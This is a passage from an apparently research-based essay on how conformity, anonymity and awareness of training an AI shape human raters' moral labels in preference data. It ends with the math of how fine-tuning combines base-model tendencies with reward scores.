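An employer's attitude may also affect whether a dissenter speaks up. Capuano and Chekroun describe a Dutch experiment in which 93 vegetarians and vegans could sign a petition for more vegan food. When the other people present refused to sign, the participants tended not to sign either. When the experimenter had expressed approval of vegan options, they signed even though the others refused. They had presumably not changed their minds about vegan food, so their reluctance to sign looks like yielding to the group. Their willingness to sign after the experimenter expressed approval could mean that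 this support made dissent easier, or that they wanted to please the experimenter. A manager who opens a consensus meeting by praising one answer could have the same two effects.

### Labels filled in by an AI

Even raters who work alone may see another opinion, because some projects have an AI suggest a label and ask a person to correct it. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, showed raters labels presented as an AI's work. They were less likely to correct a label when they had to supply the right value as well as mark the error. Raters who said they were more sceptical of AI judged the suggested labels more accurately.

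The first of those results may have little to do with respect for the AI, since leaving a label alone saves work. Raters should be less tempted to do this in preference labelling, where changing A to B takes one click, unless they also have to write a justification for overruling the suggestion. Beck's task also had correct answers, and a mistaken figure is easier to recognise than a mistaken view about funerals.

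Bocian and colleagues came closer to testing whether an AI can sway people's moral judgments. In their second study, 138 British students wore virtual reality headsets and judged the same 20 people after three avatars had given their answers. Some students believed that other participants controlled the avatars, and others believed that an AI did. Students changed 30 percent of their earlier judgments when they thought people controlled the avatars and 26 percent when they thought an AI did, a difference that could have been due to chance.

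The students therefore seem to have treated the two kinds of avatar much alike, but both figures include judgments that would have changed anyway. If those made up 15 to 20 percent of all judgments, the AI avatars' influence was only about 6 to 11 percentage points. A suggested label might have less influence than an avatar sitting across a table. In a general-knowledge quiz that Capuano and Chekroun mention, the 163 participants conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that had a robotic voice or used text.

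Even a weak influence on raters could distort preference data if the same model makes every suggestion. The influence of colleagues may partly cancel out, because colleagues in different meetings will argue for different answers. But a model that classifies B as the safer answer will probably suggest B to every rater, which would create a shared bias that hiring more raters wouldn't remove.

A developer could measure how much suggestions sway raters by using opposite hints, as de Quidt and colleagues did, suggesting A to a random half of raters and B to the other half. If 76 percent of the first group and 64 percent of the second choose A, the change of hint has moved the result by 12 points.

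### Telling learning from yielding

Informational influence can teach a rater something, for instance if a colleague points out that the mourner's mother is still alive and will be at the funeral alone, whereas under normative influence the rater only gives in. According to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, most of Asch's subjects said afterwards either that they thought they had misjudged the lines (informational) or that they hadn't wanted to seem out of step (normative), while a few seemed unaware of having given wrong answers. Such explanations are weak evidence, because someone who has given in may prefer to say that the others convinced her.

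The usual way to test whether someone's judgment has changed is to ask again in private, where a person who only yielded to the group has no further reason to pretend. But people may repeat their public answer to stay consistent, so an experimenter could have half of the subjects hear the group and answer only in private. If their answers move as much as those of people who first spoke in public, yielding explains little of the change. Asking everyone again some weeks later, along with people who never heard the group, would show whether the change lasted.

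A follow-up to the Mechanical Turk experiment, with about a thousand people, varied the quality of the reasons while keeping the size of the majority fixed. Everyone outside the baseline group read that 75 earlier participants had condemned or accepted the act, together with a typical comment. Some comments gave a reason, for instance that passengers have no right to decide who goes overboard. Others were outbursts about barbaric murderers. Comments with reasons moved ratings towards the majority by 1.09 points on the 11-point scale for the dog story and 0.86 for the lifeboat, while outbursts moved them by 0.27 and 0.08. People who merely wanted to side with the majority should have moved equally in both cases, so the result favours learning as the explanation, though the outbursts may also have put some readers off.

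*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) compared group discussion with written information. Franzen and Mader report that 38 percent of those who discussed a local political issue for 30 to 45 minutes changed their opinion, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information contradicting it. Social pressure could explain the gap, but a live discussion also lets people ask questions and hear replies to their objections. With 58 participants, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Capuano and Chekroun summarise a jury experiment with 241 students in which changes in how students assessed the evidence accounted for only part of the change in their votes. This suggests that both social pressure and persuasion affected the votes.

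The most practical way to test raters may be to give them new cases. Suppose a reviewer seems to persuade the funeral rater that the mother's situation matters. If the rater has learned this, she should choose answers like B more often in other cases where a surviving parent needs support, and keep choosing answers like A where nobody does. If she has only learned that the reviewer likes B, she will choose answers like B in both kinds of case.

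When raters genuinely learn from a reviewer's argument, the change is welcome if the developer wants the morally sounder answer. It can still make the raters unrepresentative in a survey of the community's views, because the public has not heard the argument. Even if twenty raters who attended the same persuasive session all report their views sincerely, their labels will show what people think after hearing that reviewer.

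## Does anonymity change the moral judgments people report?

Asking a rater again in private reveals her own view only if she believes the second answer is private. A rater who works alone at home may feel unobserved, but her employer can usually tell which labels are hers. Whether this affects her answers depends on whose opinion she cares about and whether she thinks those people will learn what she chose.

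### Anonymous to whom?

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, define "sensitivity bias" as misreporting that occurs because a question is sensitive. It includes social desirability bias, but also misreporting out of practical fears, such as losing money or going to jail. In their theory, a respondent misreports for this reason only if she has an audience in mind, thinks the audience could work out her answer at least roughly, thinks she knows which answer it prefers, and expects some bad consequence if she gives a different one.

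Anonymity makes it harder for the audience to work out a rater's answer, but it doesn't change what she thinks the audience prefers. Removing names may not hide her answer. If a manager sees that a team of five split four to one, an outspoken member who cast the lone vote may expect the manager to guess it was hers.

A rater can be anonymous to some audiences and not to others.

| Audience | Can it connect a label with the rater? |
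|---|---|
| The public | Rarely, unless a published dataset includes an ID that leads back to her |
| The developer | Sometimes; it may see only an ID number, or it may deal with raters directly |
| The vendor that employs her | Almost always, because it pays her and checks her work |
| The rater herself | Always |

The last row matters because Blair and colleagues count the respondent as a possible audience, and no technical measure can hide a rater's choice from herself. If the funeral rater thinks of herself as a dutiful daughter, she may choose B even when nobody else is watching.

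Raters who worked for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022 had little anonymity from the developer, because researchers discussed difficult cases with some of them in chat channels. In other projects, several companies stand between the rater and the developer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on 160 US data workers at 28 vendors, including people who rate search results and chatbot answers, whom the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed in 2025. One vendor, GlobalLogic, employs some of its workers directly and others through at least seven subcontractors. Google may therefore never learn a rater's name, but the firm that decides whether to keep her knows it. About four in five respondents were employees, not independent contractors, so their employers had their names on payroll.

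Many of these workers also had reason to fear displeasing an employer. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Most of those quoted stayed anonymous because they risked retaliation for publicly criticising their working conditions. But the survey doesn't show that anyone feared punishment for a moral judgment. The survey may also overrepresent dissatisfied workers, because it reached people through social media and worker networks.

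### Worker IDs and monitoring

On Mechanical Turk, workers and the people who post tasks know each other only by a 14-character ID. Many users thought this made them anonymous until 2013, when Matt Lease of the University of Texas and colleagues discovered that Amazon attached the same ID to everything a person did on its sites. Searching the web for an ID often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a real name and photograph (UT Austin News, *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, 2013).

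Amazon's staff told Lease that they were unlikely to break the link and would probably try to educate workers about it. In an email announcing the discovery, *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (2013), Lease urged researchers not to post worker IDs online and mentioned that some workers had asked for this. Keeping IDs out of published datasets protects workers from the public, but whoever posted the task still receives each ID with the answers. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a setting that encrypts the IDs in the file a researcher downloads. This could make workers more candid only if they knew about it before they answered.

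Some employers and researchers also monitor how people work. Web surveys often record the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest that labelling projects could use such records to find careless work, but warn that collecting them may raise privacy concerns.

Some workers already adapt to having their time monitored. Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, and 22.4 percent said that someone had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too quickly. When a task set a minimum time, 41.5 percent said they did other things until it had passed. The people checking the work would have seen a longer completion time even though the workers had not spent it answering more carefully.

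### What changes when the interviewer leaves

Survey researchers have compared the answers people give an interviewer with the answers they enter themselves. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. Across seven studies of illegal drug use, they found that self-completion raised the number of people who admitted it by a median factor of 1.3. If 10 percent told an interviewer they had used a drug, about 13 percent would admit it on a form they filled in themselves.

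In a later presentation, *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2016), Yan listed seven comparisons, and self-completion produced higher figures in all of them. The increase was 8 percent for having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, 16 percent for having a criminal conviction, 81 percent for having used cocaine and 93 percent for the number of sexual partners.

Yan also listed 13 tests in which researchers instead told people that a behaviour was common, for instance by saying that almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at some time. Reports of the behaviour rose in eight tests and fell in five. These are selected examples, not a systematic review, but they suggest that privacy increases candour more reliably than changing what people think is normal.

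Most raters already work without an interviewer, so the more useful comparisons are between different kinds of private questionnaire. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 460 results from experiments in which 125,672 people answered on paper or on a computer. People admitted more undesirable behaviour on computers, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and they answered individually rather than in a group.

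In *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, the same researchers later compared computer and paper questionnaires about personality, mental health and the tendency to present oneself favourably. The overall difference was 0.01, which is practically zero. So computers seem to help people admit to things like drug use but not to describe their own character more frankly. Moral opinions may be more like descriptions of character, since in most countries they carry no risk of arrest.

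Neither comparison separates the effect of using a computer from the effect of being anonymous. Joinson's 1999 experiment, *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, varied both. People described themselves less favorably when they were anonymous than when they were identifiable, and also when they answered online rather than on paper. The anonymous online group gave the least favorable answers, as Joinson had predicted. A rater who works online under a traceable ID has the privacy of using a computer but is not anonymous.

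A rater's answers may depend more on whether she believes she is anonymous than on whether she is. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a 2014 experiment in which people's answers to a computer depended on whether they believed a human was observing, not on whether anyone was. A rater may therefore be candid when she wrongly believes that her labels are anonymous, or hold back when she doubts a truthful promise of anonymity.

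### How large is the bias for opinions?

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labelling tasks usually ask about something else. Someone who admits to using cocaine can get into trouble with the police. A rater who chooses answer A reveals at most what she thinks about funerals, and she can always say she was judging the writing. The survey evidence on drugs and sex therefore probably overstates how much raters hide.

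Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, which let people admit something without revealing their individual answer. The bias in direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. They found almost no bias in measures of prejudice, though many people would expect respondents to hide it. Respondents did overstate their support for authoritarian regimes, under which the wrong answer might be dangerous.

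Their definitions make it possible to compare this with the funeral question. If $\pi^*$ is the share of people who really hold a view, and $f$ is the share of everyone else who falsely claim to hold it, then surveys will overstate support for the view by

$$\delta=(1-\pi^*)\,f$$

In the earlier example, 30 percent of raters privately favoured B, and another 40 percent favoured A but clicked B. That makes $f$ about 0.57 and the bias 40 percentage points, at least four times what Blair and colleagues typically found. A bias of 10 points would require only one in seven of the raters who favour A to click B. A's share would then fall from 70 to 60 percent, and the difference in reward scores from 0.85 to 0.41. A would keep about half its lead.

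Bias can more easily reverse the majority on closely divided questions. If 55 percent of raters favoured A, a 10-point bias towards B would leave A with 45 percent of the labels, and the reward model would learn to score B higher.

The formula assumes that each person has one true opinion to report or conceal. A rater who had never thought about a question before seeing it on her screen has no opinion to conceal, so anonymity can't make her answer more truthful. It might still change her answer if she would otherwise have thought about how to defend it.

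### Anonymity can make people careless

People may also answer more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for their answers. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) tested this in three studies of college students. Students who answered completely anonymously gave consistently less accurate reports and took more shortcuts in answering, even though they sometimes admitted to more undesirable things, which researchers often take as a sign of honesty. The researchers' explanation is that complete anonymity removes accountability along with embarrassment.

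Raters can easily take shortcuts in preference labelling, such as clicking the first answer that looks acceptable or always choosing the one on the left. Whether anonymity improves the data then depends on how much the answers raters give under their own names differ from their private views. Suppose that 70 percent of raters privately favour A on the funeral question, but those who work under their names show a 10-point bias towards B, so A gets 60 percent of the labels. If anonymity removes the bias but a fifth of raters now click at random, A gets 66 percent, which is closer to the share who privately favour it.

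Now suppose the same raters have to say which of two summaries is accurate, and 90 percent of careful raters get it right. Raters have no reason to hide their view of a summary, so anonymity would only add the random clicks, and the share of correct labels would fall to 82 percent.

A developer can discard careless work without knowing who did it. It could give each batch of labels a random code, include a few gold questions with obvious answers, and drop any batch that fails them. But raters might not believe the code was random, and the vendor would still need some way to pay them. Discarding batches also wouldn't restore the sense of accountability that may have made people careful.

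### Moral dilemmas in front of an audience

The survey evidence mostly concerns facts about the respondent, but a few psychologists have tested whether an audience changes moral judgments. In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) randomly assigned people to judge dilemmas about harming one person to save several, either alone or in front of observers. Observed participants made more deontological judgments, which treat the harm as wrong, especially when the harm involved direct physical contact.

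Observed participants also took longer and felt less confident. One explanation is that they hesitated between their own view and the one they wanted others to see. They may also have thought harder because someone was watching, and become less sure of what was right. In a later word-recognition task, they were more sensitive to words about warmth than to words about competence. Lee, Sul and Kim conclude that being observed had made them want to appear warm.

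Rom and Conway (2018) tested more directly whether people adjust their judgments to make an impression. In the first three of the seven studies in *The strategic moral self*, people correctly predicted that refusing to harm someone would make them seem warmer, and that accepting harm for a better outcome would make them seem more competent. The next three studies varied which of these traits the situation called for. People shifted their public judgments, but not their private ones, towards the answer that would display that trait.

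This is the strongest evidence that privacy can change a reported moral judgment, because the same incentive to impress affected only the answers that others would see. It also shows that an audience doesn't always push people towards the more cautious answer. Raters' labels may move in opposite directions depending on whether they think the reviewer admires compassion or clear reasoning. A reward model trained on those labels would learn whichever trait the reviewer seemed to admire.

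Weaker reminders of being watched have produced less consistent results. In *Surveillance Cues Enhance Moral Condemnation*, Bourrat, Baumard and McKay (2011) found that people who saw a picture of eyes before rating two moral violations condemned them more strongly than people who saw flowers. Sparks and Barclay (2015) later found no such effect in *No Effect on Condemnation of Short or Long Exposure to Eye Images*. A logo or a notice about monitoring on a labelling screen may therefore have little effect on its own. A reviewer who regularly returns labels with comments is a real audience, though less immediate than people in the same room.

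These experiments all used research participants, not raters. No published experiment appears to have varied anonymity while people labelled toxic text, judged moral questions for a dataset or compared chatbot answers. A vendor could run one cheaply by telling a random half of its raters that it would delete their IDs before anyone read the labels, and the other half that a reviewer would see their names. The vendor would have to keep its promise to delete the IDs, and ask the raters afterwards whether they had believed it.

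### What workers say about privacy

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence from people who label data is their own reports of what they do. Huang, Fleisig and Klein received 207 survey responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. All the respondents lived in the United States.

When the researchers asked workers which types of question would cause them to answer untruthfully, 20.4 percent chose questions with offensive content. The questionnaire gave identifying harmful language as an example, so this figure covers at least some labelling. It doesn't show what the untruthful answers were. Some workers may call a slur offensive because they think they should, which would be social desirability bias. Others may click anything to get an unpleasant passage off the screen, which would only add noise.

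Another 23.7 percent said they would abandon a task over offensive content. If those who leave are more sensitive to insults than those who stay, the remaining workers will rate the text as less offensive than the whole group would have. Anonymity wouldn't correct this, because the workers who left never gave an answer.

Personal questions caused more untruthfulness than offensive content did. Fifty-two percent said they would answer untruthfully about their age, 41.5 percent about their gender and 32.2 percent about their education. Such answers are a problem for a developer who wants raters to represent the public. If many raters misstate their age, the developer can't tell whether young people are overrepresented, or whether older and younger raters judge the funeral question differently.

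When the researchers asked workers in the survey under what circumstances they would respond untruthfully, 79.6 percent chose a violation of privacy and 17.1 percent chose a concern that the answer might be used against them. The only remaining option was "other", so workers could not choose "never". The result shows that privacy was the main reason workers gave for lying, but not that four-fifths of them regularly lie.

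Workers may answer inaccurately for reasons unrelated to approval. In a Reddit comment that the researchers found, one worker claimed to answer accurately and thoughtfully 99 percent of the time, except about mental health, because some people who post tasks had been known to call the police for a welfare check. Being anonymous to the public would not reassure this worker, who worried about what the person posting the task might do. A preference label is unlikely to lead to a welfare check, but a rater might have similar worries if a prompt about suicide or abuse resembled her own life and she had to explain her choice in writing.

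Worker IDs seem to have had less effect. Of the respondents, 51.3 percent said they knew about the IDs and had not changed their behaviour. They may still have been uneasy, because the questionnaire option that best fits this result also described the IDs as a concern. The question described an ID only as something that identifies each respondent and stays attached to their answers. It didn't mention that a web search for the ID might reveal a name or photograph, so the result can't show how workers would behave if they knew that.

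## Do people judge differently when they know they are teaching an AI?

Even a rater who doesn't mind who sees her label may care how it is used. A label that helps train a chatbot can affect the answers many strangers receive, so she may consider how the chatbot should behave as well as what she believes herself. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis tested whether people act differently when they know they are training an AI. Their participants were online volunteers playing a bargaining game for small sums, so the results apply only indirectly to preference raters.

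### Turning down money to teach a machine

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both are paid accordingly, and if she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

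Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people on Prolific play 24 rounds as responders, with $10 to divide in each. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. Before playing, 110 participants read that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. In every round they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group saw neither.

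Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than those who did not. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated fair offers alike, and whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no reliable difference.

Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. Participants could have recovered that loss in the later session, when the bonus would rise to 15 percent. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would then earn them an extra 45 cents.

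A second experiment tested whether people would still reject unfair offers if they did not expect to meet the AI themselves. In it, 127 people expected to meet the AI they were training, 107 read that only other participants would meet it, and 101 read nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.62 standard deviations in the first group and 0.69 in the second, and the difference between them could have been chance. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a further version in which participants read that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

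Self-interest may still have played some part. Treiman and colleagues point out that people training an AI for others may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

### Five more studies and a return visit

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

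The webcam picture was a weakness of the original design because it may have made people feel watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that when the researchers removed the picture in one version, people training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer.

The change also outlasted the training. When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept playing as they had in the first session. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although the first session took only about five minutes, which would be unusually fast for a habit to form. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or may have come to think that $2 out of $10 was unacceptable.

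Nobody has tested whether rating similarly changes raters' own opinions, but if it does, that would complicate any attempt to recover their private views. Someone who has spent months choosing answers that suit a public assistant might start to judge her own family's quarrels by the same standard. If asked in private, she would then give a sincere opinion that the job had helped to form.

### When accepting would have paid twice

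In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead had people train an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a later session. This reversed the incentive for participants who expected to make the offers themselves. Someone who planned to keep $8 and offer the AI $2 would want it to accept, and could teach it to do so by accepting $2 now. Accepting would therefore earn her money in both sessions.

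In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition driven by social norms than on deliberation aimed at personal gain.

The result is good evidence that participants weren't trying to earn as much as possible. It is weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because a participant could think carefully and decide that a machine ought to refuse insulting offers. The funeral rater could likewise choose B quickly out of habit, or after several minutes' thought about what a chatbot should tell strangers.

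### Only the people who read the notice changed

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people when their data will train an AI and to ask for their consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested whether such notices change the data. One experiment varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read an explanation of how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most did not read the explanation.

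People who agreed without reading the explanation played much like those who knew nothing about the training, while people who read it rejected more unfair offers. In another experiment, a detailed notice had no more effect than a brief one, and people spent about as long reading each.

Reading the explanation was voluntary, so the readers may have differed from the others to begin with. People who choose to find out how their data will affect others may also care more about fairness. The comparison therefore can't show how those who skipped the explanation would have behaved if they had read it. Still, it suggests that merely knowing about AI training may change very little.

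If raters react the same way, a notice would affect only some of the labels. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer A, and a quarter of raters read a paragraph about the public who will use the chatbot. If 40 percent of the readers who prefer A then choose B, A's overall share falls to 63 percent, and the difference between the two answers' reward scores falls from 0.85 to 0.53. Among the readers alone, A's share would be 42 percent, but the developer could measure that share only by recording who had read the paragraph.

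### Three explanations for the change

WashU notes that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool suggests that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers or to look fair, or they may have sincerely wanted the machine to be fairer than they are.

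A wish to please is plausible because people told that they are training an AI may guess that the researchers want it to be fair. But the 2023 instructions didn't mention fairness as an aim, or even how the AI would learn, so participants could equally have guessed that the researchers wanted a shrewd bargainer. The size of the effect also counts somewhat against this explanation. The notice about AI training produced differences of 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations without requesting anything. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, weak hints in opposite directions produced a difference of 0.13, and requests in opposite directions produced one of about 0.6. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging each person's choices over several rounds removes noise and makes a difference look larger.

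The finding about readers is inconclusive, because people can't respond to a cue they haven't read. A better test would be to tell some participants that the researchers want an AI that accepts low offers, and tell others that the researchers want one that refuses them.

If people mainly wanted to look fair to others, the webcam picture should have mattered, but the effect remained without it. People who agreed to the training without reading the explanation also knew that an AI would learn from their choices, yet they behaved like people who didn't know. This is evidence against the idea that an AI audience alone makes people act more fairly. People may still have wanted to look fair to themselves, which would have cost them only about five cents. Treiman and colleagues suggest that larger rewards might have made people less willing to sacrifice money, since people accept more unfair offers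 when more is at stake.

Several results are consistent with people sincerely wanting to make the AI fairer. They gave up as much to train an AI that only others would meet as one they would meet themselves, and those who read about its effect on future participants changed their behaviour. But according to TRIADS, the effect was no weaker when nobody in the study was going to meet the AI. This suggests that protecting future participants wasn't the main motive, although people may have imagined that the AI would be used elsewhere. A wish to teach the AI could have started a habit, but it can't directly explain why the effect persisted after training, when there was no AI left to teach.

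These experiments also compared different groups of people. No participant stated both what they would accept for themselves and what they thought a machine should do, so the experiments can't show that any one person held two standards.

### One standard for oneself and another for a machine

People may sincerely want a machine to follow a different standard from their own, which would be a serious objection to the suspicion that raters hide their views. The funeral rater may think that staying away can be right and also believe, without seeking anyone's approval, that a public assistant should say B. She might reason that the assistant knows nothing about this family, and that someone who goes can leave early, but someone who stays away can't go later. She would say A to a close friend whose father she had known. Clicking B would then express her private moral judgment about what the assistant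 should say.

This kind of gap is easy to explain in money games. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, describe a simple economic model in which breaking a norm has a psychological cost. For someone who gives less than the norm requires,

$$u=x-\gamma(c-c^*)^2$$

Here $x$ is the money she keeps, $c$ is what she gives, $c^*$ is what the norm requires, and $\gamma$ is how much she wants to follow it. Suppose she can divide $10 as she likes, the norm is $5, and $\gamma$ is 0.25. Giving $5 is worth 5 to her. Giving $3 is worth $7-0.25\times 4=6$, more than any other amount, so she gives $3. But if someone asks her how a machine should divide other people's money, she gains nothing by naming a low figure. If she agrees with the norm, she can sincerely answer $5.

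On this account, people who know they are training an AI could make choices closer to their moral judgments. A responder who would normally accept a $2 offer she thinks is unfair has a reason to reject it when an AI is learning from her.

The funeral rater's case is different because she thinks A is right, rather than believing she should attend and being tempted to stay away. To prefer B for the assistant, she needs a reason specific to the assistant, such as its ignorance of the family. Such reasons can also favour A, since someone might think that a machine that knows so little shouldn't tell people to go. The objection explains how raters' labels could sincerely differ from their own views, but it doesn't predict the direction of the difference.

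It can still change how to interpret a set of labels. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters privately favoured A, but 40 of those 70 clicked B. Suppose that 25 of the 40 sincerely think a public assistant should say B, and the other 15 click B to win approval. Without the wish for approval, 55 raters would choose B and 45 would choose A, and A's reward score minus B's would be −0.20 instead of −0.85. A developer who wanted to know what raters think the assistant should say would get the right winner from the original labels, but with an exaggerated lead. A developer who wanted to know what raters themselves think about funerals would get the wrong winner even if no rater sought approval.

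A sincere judgment can also depend on a mistaken belief about other people. Suppose the rater wants the assistant to say B because she thinks most users would find A shocking. She isn't hiding anything, but her label depends on the norm she perceives. If most users privately agree with A, her reason for choosing B is mistaken.

### Cars and delegated decisions

According to Niszczota and Antoniou's summary, a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people agree a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if this would save more lives, but would be unwilling to own one that did. A wish to look good does not easily explain this alone, because someone who only wanted approval could have said they would own the car too.

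The car findings give some support to the objection, because people can answer differently about a machine for everyone and a machine for themselves. A rater might similarly want a chatbot to say B to the public but prefer to hear A when she asks it herself. In 2022, OpenAI had raters break ties by considering which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which would lead her to choose A. But people have a selfish reason not to want a car that might sacrifice them, and the funeral rater has no comparable stake in what a stranger decides.

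Niszczota and Antoniou tested more directly whether people apply different norms to machines. They asked 1,153 people in the UK, recruited as a representative sample, to rate eleven ways of dividing £10 with someone who had no say. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others that a person had left it to a large language model. As in Krupka and Weber's method, respondents could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure perceived norms.

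An equal split received the highest average rating whether a person or a model was deciding, which counts against the idea that people expect more generosity from machines. However, nearly twice as many people considered giving away the whole £10 most appropriate when a model was deciding, which does suggest a more generous standard. Respondents also rated the model's decision lower than a person's identical decision whenever the other person received £7 or less. The differences were between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, and were larger for selfish divisions than for generous ones. This pattern suggests a stricter standard of fairness for models, but the equal split was also rated 0.20 lower, so respondents may partly have disapproved of leaving the decision to a model at all.

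In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so, which is consistent with participants in the 2025 experiments being willing to teach an AI to refuse unfair offers. They made no reliable distinction between rejecting a stingy offer from a model and rejecting one from a person, although they should have found rejecting the model's more acceptable if they held machines to a stricter standard of fairness. They found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's only when the offer gave the responder more than half.

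These results weaken the claim that people generally want machines to be fairer than humans. They are less relevant to the funeral rater, because a model that divides one person's money acts as that person's agent, while a chatbot advises the public. The payment also encouraged respondents to predict each other's answers, so many could privately want a stricter standard for machines without realising that others do too.

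### From dividing money to choosing between texts

People playing these games mostly agree on what is fair, so everyone who wants to teach the AI fairness will bias it in roughly the same direction relative to how people normally behave. A quarrel about a funeral has no obvious fair answer like an equal split. Some raters may want the assistant to be more dutiful than they are, and others more tolerant, so their adjustments could partly cancel out. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency.

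People may also want to teach a machine something other than fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Teaching Tay was closer to preference labelling than a bargaining game is, because Tay learned from text, but its users had no employer to check their work. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a newer preprint by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Partisan by proxy*, on favouritism towards one's own group when training AI. A rater who feels loyal to a religious or political group may want the assistant to share that group's view of family duty.

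When people behave better because they know they are training an AI, they can mislead its developer about how people usually behave, even if everyone welcomes the improvement. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and that the resulting car could be dangerous in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights. Likewise, a chatbot trained on what raters think people ideally owe their parents could give advice that few of those raters would follow. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the developer wants to describe how people live or to offer them moral guidance.

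Raters also differ less in their knowledge of training than participants in the experiments did. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day will almost certainly notice that an AI is involved, even if she doesn't know exactly how the company will use her labels. The results from *Opting In?* suggest that this general awareness may not matter much, but that a few sentences about the people who will receive the answers could. Two developers collecting labels on the same funeral question might therefore get different results because only one described the chatbot's future users and its raters read the description.

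## Does feedback data encode public norms a second time?

Raters who think about a chatbot's future users may favour answers that the public would approve of. The chatbot may already favour such answers, because its base model learned from advice columns, sermons, novels and forum arguments. When people write about family duty, for example, they often express the views they are willing to profess in public. Raters who label by the perceived norm could then be teaching the model a norm it had already learned from text.

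Feedback data would encode public norms a second time only if three conditions hold. Text must already have taught base models to favour the approved answer. Raters must report what they think others approve of instead of their private moral judgments. Fine-tuning must add the labels' influence to the text's influence instead of replacing it. The last condition follows from the mathematics of fine-tuning.

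### How fine-tuning combines text and labels

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a paper on correcting for rater bias, give the standard solution for fine-tuning that rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)$ and $P_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the starting model, respectively, give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the scores have more influence when $\beta$ is small. $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Direct preference optimization aims for the same solution.

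When we compare two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(B\mid x)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(A\mid x)}=\frac{P_{\text{start}}(B\mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(A\mid x)}\times e^{\,(r(x,B)-r(x,A))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model favours B, the dutiful answer to the funeral question, by three to one, and raters are privately split 50:50. If they label honestly, the two answers get equal scores, so the second factor is 1 and B stays at 75 percent instead of moving to the raters' 50 percent.

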